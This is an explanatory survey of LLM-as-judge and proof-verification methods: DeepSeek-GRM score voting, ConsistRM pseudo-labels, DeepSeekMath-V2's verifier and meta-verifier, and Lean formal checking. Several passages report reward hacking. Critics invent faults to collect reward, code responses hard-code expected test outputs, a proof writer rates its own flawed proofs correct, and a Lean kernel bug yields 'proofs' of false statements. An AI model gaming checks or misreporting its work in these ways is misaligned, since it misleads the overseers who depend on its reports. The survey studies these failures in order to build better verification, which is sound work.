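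Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM on Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The judge receives a question with one or more responses and does three things:

1. It writes principles for judging this particular question and gives each one a weight.
2. It criticises each response against those principles.
3. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

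In one example, a student asked for a review of behavioural neuroscience that uses analogies or metaphors. The judge gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage of the core material, and 20% each to clarity and engagement. It scored the two responses 8 and 9, matching the known preference for the second. A conventional reward model trained on the same preference data chose the first.

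### Adding up the scores

To vote, DeepSeek-GRM samples k critiques and adds up the scores. If Sᵢⱼ is the score that critique j gives response i, the total is:

Sᵢ* = Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₖ

Suppose four critiques score two responses as follows:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Critique 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Critique 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Critique 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Critique 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 30 |

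The first critique alone would give a tie, and the second alone would put B ahead, but A's total is slightly higher. A single score can take only ten values, while a sum of four can be any whole number from 4 to 40, so the sum can separate two good responses that would both get an 8 from a single critique. This matters for training because identical rewards produce no update.

Adding scores can pick a different winner than counting preferences. If three critiques each scored A at 7 and B at 8, and a fourth scored A at 9 and B at 4, A would win by 30 to 28 even though three of the four critiques preferred B. This helps if the fourth critique's low score for B reflects a serious error, but hurts if there is no such error.

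Liu and colleagues also shuffle the order of the responses before each sample. Otherwise, a judge that tends to favour the first response would add the same bias to every score.

In one of their test cases, the vote corrected a mistake. The task was to write a JavaScript function for a number sequence, and only the second response had the right formula for odd positions. The first critique wrongly marked both formulas as faulty and scored the responses 8 and 8. The next two found the real error and scored them 5 and 9, then 7 and 10, which brought the totals to 20 and 27.

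### Training on known preferences

DeepSeek-GRM's training used preference labels throughout. The labels came from DeepSeek's internal data and from public datasets such as HelpSteer2-Preference and UltraFeedback. Liu and colleagues relabelled part of UltraFeedback because they found quality problems. For mathematics, they made preference pairs by checking solutions against the gold answers.

The first training stage was rejection sampling, the generate-and-filter approach that Critic-CoT also used. An older DeepSeek model wrote three critiques of each set of responses. The researchers discarded any critique that didn't give the known best response the highest score, and dropped items on which all three critiques succeeded, since these were too easy. They also had the model try each item once more with the best response named in the prompt. This produced usable critiques of harder items,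 but in some of them, especially on reasoning tasks, the model took shortcuts, because it could work back from the verdict without finding the reason for it.

In the second stage, the judge wrote its own principles and critiques and was trained on them with GRPO, the algorithm used in TTRL. A critique received a reward of 1 if its scores put the preferred response first and −1 otherwise. For single responses to questions with checkable answers, the judge had to output 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Training required a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, because with a weak one the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of test question and became biased on others.

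Liu and colleagues also used the labels to train a second model, which they call a meta reward model. It predicts whether a critique's scores put the right response first. Before a guided vote, the system ranks the critiques by this prediction and discards the lower half. In the JavaScript example, the meta model scored the mistaken critique −15.8 and the two correct ones 1.3 and 1.7.

### Do self-written principles help?

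Before training the judge, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles improved the verdicts of existing models. In one condition, each model wrote its own principles. In another, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the responses four times per item, and they kept only the principles that led to the right verdict. The table shows accuracy on Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons, and IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions.

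| | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles raised Gemma's score on Chat Hard by about five points and made almost no difference in the other three cases. Filtered principles helped in every case, but the filter used the correct verdict on the item being tested, which a developer wouldn't have for a new question. The experiment shows that better principles would help a judge, but it doesn't show how to get them.

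Training seems to have provided some of the benefit of filtering the principles. GPT-4o scored 78.1% on Chat Hard and 58.3% on IFEval when it used principles written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM, which no one had selected using the test labels. These scores were slightly higher than with the filtered principles. Removing the principles from DeepSeek-GRM lowered its average score from 69.9% to 67.5%.

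### What 32 votes add

Liu and colleagues measured how often the judge chose the best response on four sets of comparisons. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. PPE has one set based on crowdsourced preferences and another based on objectively correct answers. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
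| One critique, most likely wording | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| One critique, sampled at random | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 votes | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 32 critiques, guided vote | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The reported gains of 3.1 points for 32 votes and 4.9 for the guided vote use a randomly sampled critique as the baseline. But a developer who wanted only one critique would use the most likely wording, since it scores better and takes the same compute. Against that baseline, 32 votes add 1.1 points and the guided vote adds 2.9. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the second model, which was trained on preference labels to identify unreliable critiques.

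With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5% on RewardBench, about the same as the 88.4% scored by a 671-billion-parameter version that wrote one critique. However, the larger judge was trained only with the rejection-sampling stage, on 50,000 examples, and without reinforcement learning, so these scores don't cleanly compare the effects of voting and model size.

Voting helped least where the judge lacked the relevant knowledge. On the PPE correctness set, where guessing would give 50%, 32 votes raised accuracy from 59.8% to only 60.4%. With the reference answer in the prompt, the same judge scored 91.6%. On the set's programming questions, its accuracy was 50.1% with one critique and 49.9% with 32 votes. A conventional reward model trained on the same preference data reached 68.8%. Written critiques are easier to inspect than a bare number, but they aren't always more accurate.

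The labels for open-ended answers can also be questionable. In one comparison, a user complains that an assistant's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. In the first response, the assistant admits that it has no access to live prices and explains how to find them. In the second, it apologises and lists new "real-time" prices. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the first by 7 to 5, which Liu and colleagues count as an error because the benchmark's label favours the second. When they checked samples of the judge's errors by hand, they sometimes disagreed with the label.

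### ConsistRM: pseudo-labels from current and earlier verdicts

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the preference labels with the judge's own verdicts. The judge compares two responses, writes a few criteria and an analysis, and picks the better one without scoring either. A verdict for the first response counts as −1, and a verdict for the second counts as 1.

During training, the judge gives eight verdicts on each pair. ConsistRM averages them, then adds the average of the pseudo-labels it gave the same pair earlier in training. The sign of the sum becomes the new pseudo-label:

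new label = sign(average of current verdicts + average of earlier labels)

Suppose three of the eight verdicts favour the second response, so the current average is (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25. If two of three earlier labels favoured the second response, their average is 0.33. The sum is 0.08, so the new label favours the second response even though most of the current verdicts favour the first. If the sum is exactly zero, the pair gets no label and every verdict on it scores zero.

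The memory of earlier labels makes a label hard to change. After a pair's first label, the memory is exactly 1 or −1. The eight new verdicts can cancel this if they all disagree with it, but they can't reverse it. In the algorithm as Liang and colleagues write it, a label changes only after a unanimous contrary vote on one pass through the data and a large contrary majority on a later pass, and training lasts only four passes. In practice, ConsistRM's labels are therefore close to the fixed labels that kept training stable in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments.

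The reward also has a small component for the critique itself. A separate model converts each critique into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program ranks the eight critiques by how similar they are to one another. The most typical ones get a bonus of 0.1 if their verdict matches the pseudo-label. The possible rewards are:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not follow the required format | −5 |
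| Valid, but the pair has no pseudo-label | 0 |
| Verdict contradicts the pseudo-label | −1 |
| Verdict matches the pseudo-label | 1 |
| Verdict matches, and the critique is among the most typical | 1.1 |

### Results against labelled training

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. They compared ConsistRM with reinforcement learning on the human labels and with TTRL, which uses only the current majority verdict. These are average accuracies on five benchmarks:

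| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| TTRL | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM also beat training on human labels by 1.3 points with Qwen3-14B and by 1.6 with Llama-3.1-8B. The lead was only about a point, but it appeared with all four models.

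With Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the lead came from JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct. The judge scored 56.1% there with ConsistRM and 51.1% with human labels, while scores on the other four benchmarks differed by at most 0.4 points. Liang and colleagues count a JudgeBench verdict as right only if the judge chooses the correct response in both orders, so a judge can improve its score by becoming less sensitive to the order of the responses. With Qwen3-8B, the largest difference was on PPE's crowdsourced preferences (67.7% against 65.4%).

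One possible reason a judge learns more from its own labels than from human ones is that human preferences are noisy, as Lambert's rule of thumb suggests, while a pseudo-label at least reflects a pattern the model can reproduce. The pseudo-labels were also fairly accurate, agreeing with the human labels on 80% of pairs at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps. When the researchers removed the pairs with wrong pseudo-labels and trained again, average accuracy hardly changed (73.3% against 73.5%). This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that scattered errors do much less damage than errors in the same direction.

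Liang and colleagues describe the method as training "without human annotations", but they used human labels to choose the training pairs. They removed the easy pairs, on which the judge matched the human label in all eight attempts, leaving about 12,100 pairs for Qwen3-8B. A developer with no labels couldn't apply this filter.

### When the judge agrees with its own bias

ConsistRM rewards repeated verdicts even when they come from a bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this problem in Qwen3-8B without ConsistRM training. On JudgeBench, the model's individual verdicts matched its majority verdict 98.7% of the time, but it changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. On those pairs, it must have been wrong in one of the two orders, and asking again in that order would nearly always have produced the same mistake.

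DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the responses between samples, so a preference for one position tends to cancel out. ConsistRM's published algorithm uses the same order for all eight verdicts. If position determines the first pseudo-label for a pair, the memory makes that label hard to change.

The critique bonus could strengthen a bias too. When all eight verdicts match the pseudo-label, only the 0.1 bonus separates their rewards, and GRPO magnifies this small difference by dividing by the standard deviation. If half the critiques get the bonus, their advantages are 1 and the others' are −1, the same as if the judge had been evenly split on the verdict. The update then favours whatever reasoning the judge already uses most.

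An ablation gives some support for this concern. Without the memory, Qwen3-8B's average fell to 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model. That version is roughly TTRL plus the critique bonus, and TTRL alone scored 71.7%. The bonus seems to help only when the memory keeps the labels stable, but the evidence is weak because the differences are about one point and may come from single training runs.

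The bias tests are more encouraging, since ConsistRM didn't amplify position or style bias in these runs. When a RewardBench verdict counted only if it was right with the responses in both orders, Qwen3-4B scored 69.7% before training, 71.4% after training on human labels and 74.2% with ConsistRM. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge is swayed by style, ConsistRM raised Qwen3-8B from 75.8% to 78.3%, about the same as training on human labels. But training made only four passes over one dataset, so these results can't rule out the collapse that longer training on majority answers caused in mathematics. A judge that always chose the first response would cast perfectly consistent votes, and only the memory of earlier labels would count against it.

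### Voting on verdicts or criticising them

A judge can also read a set of sampled verdicts and criticise them before choosing. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) compared this with an ordinary vote, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge on 350 JudgeBench pairs of responses written by GPT-4o.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one verdict | 64.6% |
| Structured prompt, one verdict | 74.0% |
| Structured prompt, vote over 10 verdicts | 77.7% |
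| Structured prompt, critique of the same 10 verdicts | 78.6% |

The structured prompt contains instructions for the judge to study the material, explain it to someone who doesn't know the subject, look for gaps in the explanation, and simplify it. Morandi attributes most of the improvement to this prompt. But the plain prompt allowed the judge to output only a letter, so the 9.4-point gain largely reflects the difference between some reasoning and none. Morandi's early tests suggest that the stricter output format accounts for about three of those points. In a pilot with only 50 pairs, the structured prompt scored three to seven points higher than a simple instruction to think step by step, a difference of about two to four pairs.

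The final critique's 0.9-point advantage over the vote is well within sampling error. The critique was right on 275 of the 350 pairs and the vote on 272. An accuracy near 78% on 350 pairs has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but this overstates the uncertainty of the comparison because both methods used the same pairs and the same ten verdicts. A better estimate comes from the pairs on which the methods disagreed, which Morandi counts as 24. If each method were equally likely to be right on each of these, the gap between them would typically be about five pairs, or 1.4 points.

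Morandi's count of the disagreements doesn't match the accuracies. It has the critic right on 18 of the 24 disagreements and the vote on 6, which would put the critic 12 pairs ahead, but the accuracies put it only three ahead. The critic gave no readable verdict on about five pairs, which Morandi counted as wrong, but even five extra losses would leave it seven ahead. The 18 to 6 split would be convincing if it were correct, since chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. When Morandi repeated the comparison three times on 100 pairs, the critic averaged 78.0% and the vote 77.4%. The best estimate is therefore a gain of less than one point, and the true gain could easily be zero.

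The extra critique adds about 700 output tokens to the ten verdicts, which take about 480 each. Going from one structured verdict to ten added about 4,300 tokens and gained 3.7 points, or 13 pairs. The critique has a clearer advantage when the outputs are free text, because a critic can compare answers that can't be compared by voting.

Neither method helped when all ten verdicts shared an error. In some coding pairs, one response passed the visible tests only because it hard-coded the expected outputs. The judge read the code without running it, and all ten verdicts missed the hard-coding. Morandi also found pairs where the judge preferred the longer or more polished response although its content was wrong. The critic was the same model and had the same preference.

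### Use in released models

Before it published DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek had already used DeepSeek-V3's own judgments, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions during the model's training (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Six votes raised the model's RewardBench score from 87.0% to 89.6%. Reasoning improved most, from 84.3% to 89.2%, while the score for ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%.

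*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a model on hard-to-verify tasks, using written rubrics instead of a conventional reward model. The model also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this works with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Even a small set may be important, because a model that grades its own work can't penalise mistakes it doesn't recognise.

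## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof critic whose criticisms are themselves checked

A critic rewarded only for matching an expert's score can earn full reward while inventing the faults it reports. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that they found this flaw while training a DeepSeek model to grade mathematical proofs. Suppose an expert scored a proof 0 because its third step is false. A critic that also scores it 0 but reports an error in a correct step earns the same reward as one that finds the real error.

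Critic-CoT could test a critique by checking whether the revised solution reached the gold answer, although some bad critiques still passed. Many proofs have no final answer to match, and even when a problem has one, a model can reach it through faulty logic. Shao and colleagues therefore needed a way to check the critique itself.

### Checking the reported faults

The critic, which Shao and colleagues call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and gives one of three scores:

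- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The 17,503 proof problems came from a competition mathematics website. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them. In the first version of the training, the verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so it earned 0.5 for giving a score of 0.5 to a proof the expert gave 0.

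To stop the verifier from inventing faults, the researchers added a second critic, the meta-verifier, which reads the critique alongside the problem and the proof. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. A critique gets 0 if all its reported faults are false, 0.5 if only some are false or if the faults are real but don't justify the score, and 1 otherwise. The researchers trained the meta-verifier on critiques that experts had rated by these rules.

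The verifier's new reward multiplies the two parts, and a critique in the wrong format gets nothing:

reward = format × score reward × critique rating

For a proof that experts scored 0, the rules give these rewards:

| Verifier's critique | Score reward | Critique rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, real fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, one real fatal error and one invented | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
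| Score 0, invented error only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 1, no faults reported | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a limit of the meta-verifier. It is instructed to accept the fault-finding in any critique that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. It therefore catches false alarms but not missed errors. At this stage, the experts' scores discourage missed errors, because a verifier that gives a fatally flawed proof a perfect score gets a score reward of zero.

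The extra reward made the critiques more trustworthy. Their average rating on proofs held out from training rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the reward, so some of the rise may come from critiques that it rates higher but that are no more accurate.

Later evidence shows that the underlying problem is common. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had ten models judge 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts had analysed every proof in full. Another model then compared each critique with the experts' analysis, a task on which it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. The results for four of the judges, in percent, were:

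| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. The test is harder than an ordinary batch of proofs because Kong and colleagues favoured proofs that had received different verdicts when the same judge assessed them repeatedly.

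They also trained a 35-billion-parameter open model with each kind of reward. Rewarding only the verdict raised the share of invalid proofs the model rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%. Rewarding sound reasons as well raised it to 72.1%, and the model accepted about the same share of valid proofs either way. Better reasons seemed to bring better verdicts here, but the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is about four proofs at most. The reward also used more information than DeepSeek's, because it compared each critique with an expert's full analysis of the proof.

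### Training the proof writer to assess its own work

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier's score as the reward for a model that writes proofs, which they wanted to find and repair its own errors. But when they asked it to write a proof and grade it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could repair a proof once the verifier had pointed out the flaws, so it was mainly weak at judging its own work.

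They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. After each proof, the writer produces a critique of it in the verifier's format. The verifier scores the proof and also checks the self-critique, since by this point one model does the work of both verifier and meta-verifier. The reward is:

total = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward

self-assessment reward = (1 − distance between the writer's score and the verifier's) × critique rating

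These formulas give the following rewards:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's self-assessment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no faults reported | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5, with an invented fault | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with the real fault | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, no faults reported | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with the real fault | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no faults reported | 0.00 |

The writer gets a higher reward for reporting a real fault than for leaving it out, and for producing a better proof than for accurately describing the faults of a worse one. It does best by repairing every fault it can find and reporting the rest. But all these rewards depend on how the verifier scores the proof. If the verifier misses a fatal error and the writer reports no faults, the proof gets the full reward of 1.

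### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed newly labelled proofs to keep up. Experts took longer over these harder proofs. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's critiques to work from, then automated the whole procedure:

1. The verifier writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier runs m separate checks. A majority of them must confirm the critique.
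3. If the meta-verifier confirms at least k of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If it confirms none of the critiques that report a fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the proof goes to an expert or drops out of the training data.

The paper gives no values for n, m or k. Suppose they are 8, 5 and 2, and that five critiques of a proof find nothing wrong and score it 1, one scores it 0.5, and two score it 0. If at least three of the five checks confirm each of the two lowest critiques, the proof gets a 0, however many of the other critiques found nothing wrong. A majority vote over the eight scores would have given it a 1.

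The method relies on the idea that checking a named fault is easier than finding one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on solutions to research-level problems. On a scale of how well its judgments separated good from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged whether a proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The second task is easier partly because the judge doesn't have to find the error, but this also means it can't confirm an error that nobody has proposed.

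Writing more critiques makes the search more thorough. If a single critique catches a flaw 20% of the time, at least one of eight will catch it 83% of the time:

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

If the labelling requires two confirmed critiques, and the meta-verifier confirms every real fault, about half of these flawed proofs get a low score. Another third have only one confirmed critique and go to experts or are discarded. The remaining 17% get a 1 because no critique found the flaw.

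This calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that the verifier catches the flaw 40% of the time in half of the flawed proofs and never in the other half. The average catch rate per critique is still 20%, but eight critiques now catch a flaw in only 49% of the flawed proofs, and adding more critiques cannot raise that above 50%.

The meta-verifier's checks guard against the opposite mistake, which is inventing a fault in a correct proof. If each critique has a 10% chance of doing this, at least one of eight critiques will do so 57% of the time. Suppose a single check wrongly confirms an invented fault 20% of the time. If the checks err independently, a majority of five will be wrong 6% of the time, which cuts the chance that any invented fault survives from 57% to about 5%.

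Kong and colleagues' results show how large blind spots can be. Their final system accepts a proof only if all eight of its verdicts are favourable. Compared with a single verdict, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If every invalid proof had the same 77% chance of rejection each time, eight verdicts would have caught virtually all of them. Likewise, if every valid proof had the same 81.4% chance of acceptance each time, only 19% would have been accepted all eight times. The verdicts on any one proof must therefore have nearly always agreed, and 15% of the invalid proofs passed all eight times.

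DeepSeek's procedure labels a flawed proof 1 if it passes every critique, then uses it to train the verifier. The verifier is then rewarded for accepting the flaw it missed. A wrong majority answer can reinforce itself similarly in TTRL, but in DeepSeek's procedure one confirmed critique is enough to prevent a label of 1.

Experts scored the first proofs and rated the first critiques, and they continued to label proofs with the verifier's help in the early rounds of training. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced theirs entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figure.

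### Results from the verifier and from experts

The system's own verifier graded two of the tests. The first used 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national high-school competition, and DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was trained to score well with this verifier and the other models were not.

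In the second test, on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model could revise each proof up to seven times. Average scores rose with the number of revisions. The verifier also gave much higher scores than average to the proofs the model itself scored highest. This shows that the model learned to predict the verifier's scores, which is useful only as far as those scores are correct.

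Experts graded the competition results, which are stronger evidence:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, and the best human contestant scored 90.

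These scores required a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques before the first revision. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs and wrote eight revisions of each, using a different critique for each revision, which gave 512 new proofs. The search ran for up to 16 rounds and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 of its critiques.

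A search this large can turn up flawed proofs that the verifier passes. An error that a single critique catches 5% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting past all 64. If all 512 revisions in a round contained such an error, about 19 would pass. Judging by the experts' marks, this seldom happened on these problems. Experts judged 20 of the 24 problems across the three competitions fully solved, and the proofs for those 20 had passed all 64 critiques. On the other four, the model had usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

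DeepSeek's own experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind. The model scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half, where a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7%, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek’s latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. The other models' scores came from the benchmark's makers, so small differences between those scores and DeepSeek's mean little.

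### Proof checking in late 2026

Models have since moved from competition problems to research, where few people are qualified to check the results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

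Nie and colleagues used frontier models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each on a central problem in its field. One part of their system proposed errors and another checked them, much as in DeepSeek's labelling. Experts confirmed that the system found real mistakes in all 11, though the main conclusions held after revision. In a separate paper on the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, the system found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

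About 45% of the October manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean's central component, the kernel, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe it as a small trusted program that checks untrusted proofs. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it sounds.

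Lean's guarantee applies to the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Lean does not check the translation from words to symbols, so a Lean proof, like the Python checks used with TTRL, could confirm the duck-egg answer that leaves out the muffins.

Xena gives a subtler example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A direct translation using Lean's "natural numbers" is false, because they include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A translation that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

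In research mathematics, checking the translation can take a lot of work. A Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked all of them.

The Lean code may also cover only part of a paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six manuscripts on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which a single counterexample would disprove. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What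 did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, but the manuscripts state that there are infinitely many.

Some of these checks are automatic. Lean's Comparator tool takes the theorem from one file and the proof from another, and tests whether the proof establishes that theorem using only permitted axioms. A person still has to read the theorem and decide whether it matches the paper.

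The kernel can have bugs too. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, even a false one, even under Comparator. Three days earlier, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, but it depended on the bug. The developers say they pushed a fix within an hour of the report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). A separately written checker did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

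### What a pass from each checker means

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms unless the kernel has a bug. One pass is enough because Lean's verdict doesn't depend on chance. A critic's acceptance means only that it found no error. Sixty-four acceptances are better evidence than one, but they all come from the same model.

A critic's rejection can be more informative than Lean's. Lean rejects incomplete or badly written code even when the theorem is true and the proof on paper is sound. A good critique identifies the step that fails and explains why, which helps the writer revise the proof.

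The difference also matters when the checker supplies a training reward. A proof writer trained against a critic can earn reward for proofs with any flaw the critic tends to miss, including one hidden by confident wording. With Lean as the checker, a false proof earns reward only if the kernel has a bug or the statement was badly chosen. These problems are rarer, and developers can fix them once someone notices.

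Lean's main disadvantage is the work of writing the proof in code. Anthropic's Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary papers take far less. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can verify their own results. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

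For proofs with no code, the choice is still between critics and human reviewers. Nie and colleagues measured how many invalid solutions a critic could reject while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. On research-level problems, a vote over 16 verdicts from gpt-oss-120b rejected 36% of the invalid solutions. Proposing errors and checking them separately raised this to 58%. Training the model that checks them raised it to 62%, which would still have left 38% to reach a human reviewer. Nie and colleagues used a weaker model to imitate problems beyond a critic's own ability, and they set the rejection threshold on the test data, which slightly inflates the results.

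## A 37-model study of models verifying their own and others' solutions

DeepSeek's proof writer was poor at judging its own proofs. Lu and colleagues tested how general this problem is by having language models judge their own solutions, those of closely related models, and those of models from other families. Unlike the model in Critic-CoT, these models had no extra training as critics. Two earlier papers had given reasons to doubt that a model can check its own work.

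### Writing, recognising and explaining

A model may recognise a flaw in an answer without being able to avoid it or explain it to someone else. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured these three abilities separately in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained the same OpenAI models on all three tasks, so that a difference between two abilities would not come from a difference in knowledge.

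To put the abilities on one scale, they compared the quality of the answers that each one produces:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and criticises both. A person judges how serious each valid criticism is, and the answer with the less serious one wins.

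In one task, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. Discrimination only requires it to recognise that the answer is wrong, while critique requires it to say that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.

Discrimination and critique both beat generation, except where the models could not do the task at all. Critique beat discrimination on addition and a reading test, but discrimination beat critique on summarising texts and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model sets variables to true or false so that every condition holds. For summaries, the gap between discrimination and critique stayed roughly constant as models grew. Saunders and colleagues suggest that models have relevant knowledge that does not appear in their critiques.

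The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. A discriminator can use clues that aren't flaws, such as a writing style it associates with careless answers. A person discards a critic's invalid objections, so the critic can benefit from a doubtful one that happens to be right.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again, with no outside information. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The percentages of correct answers were:

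| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

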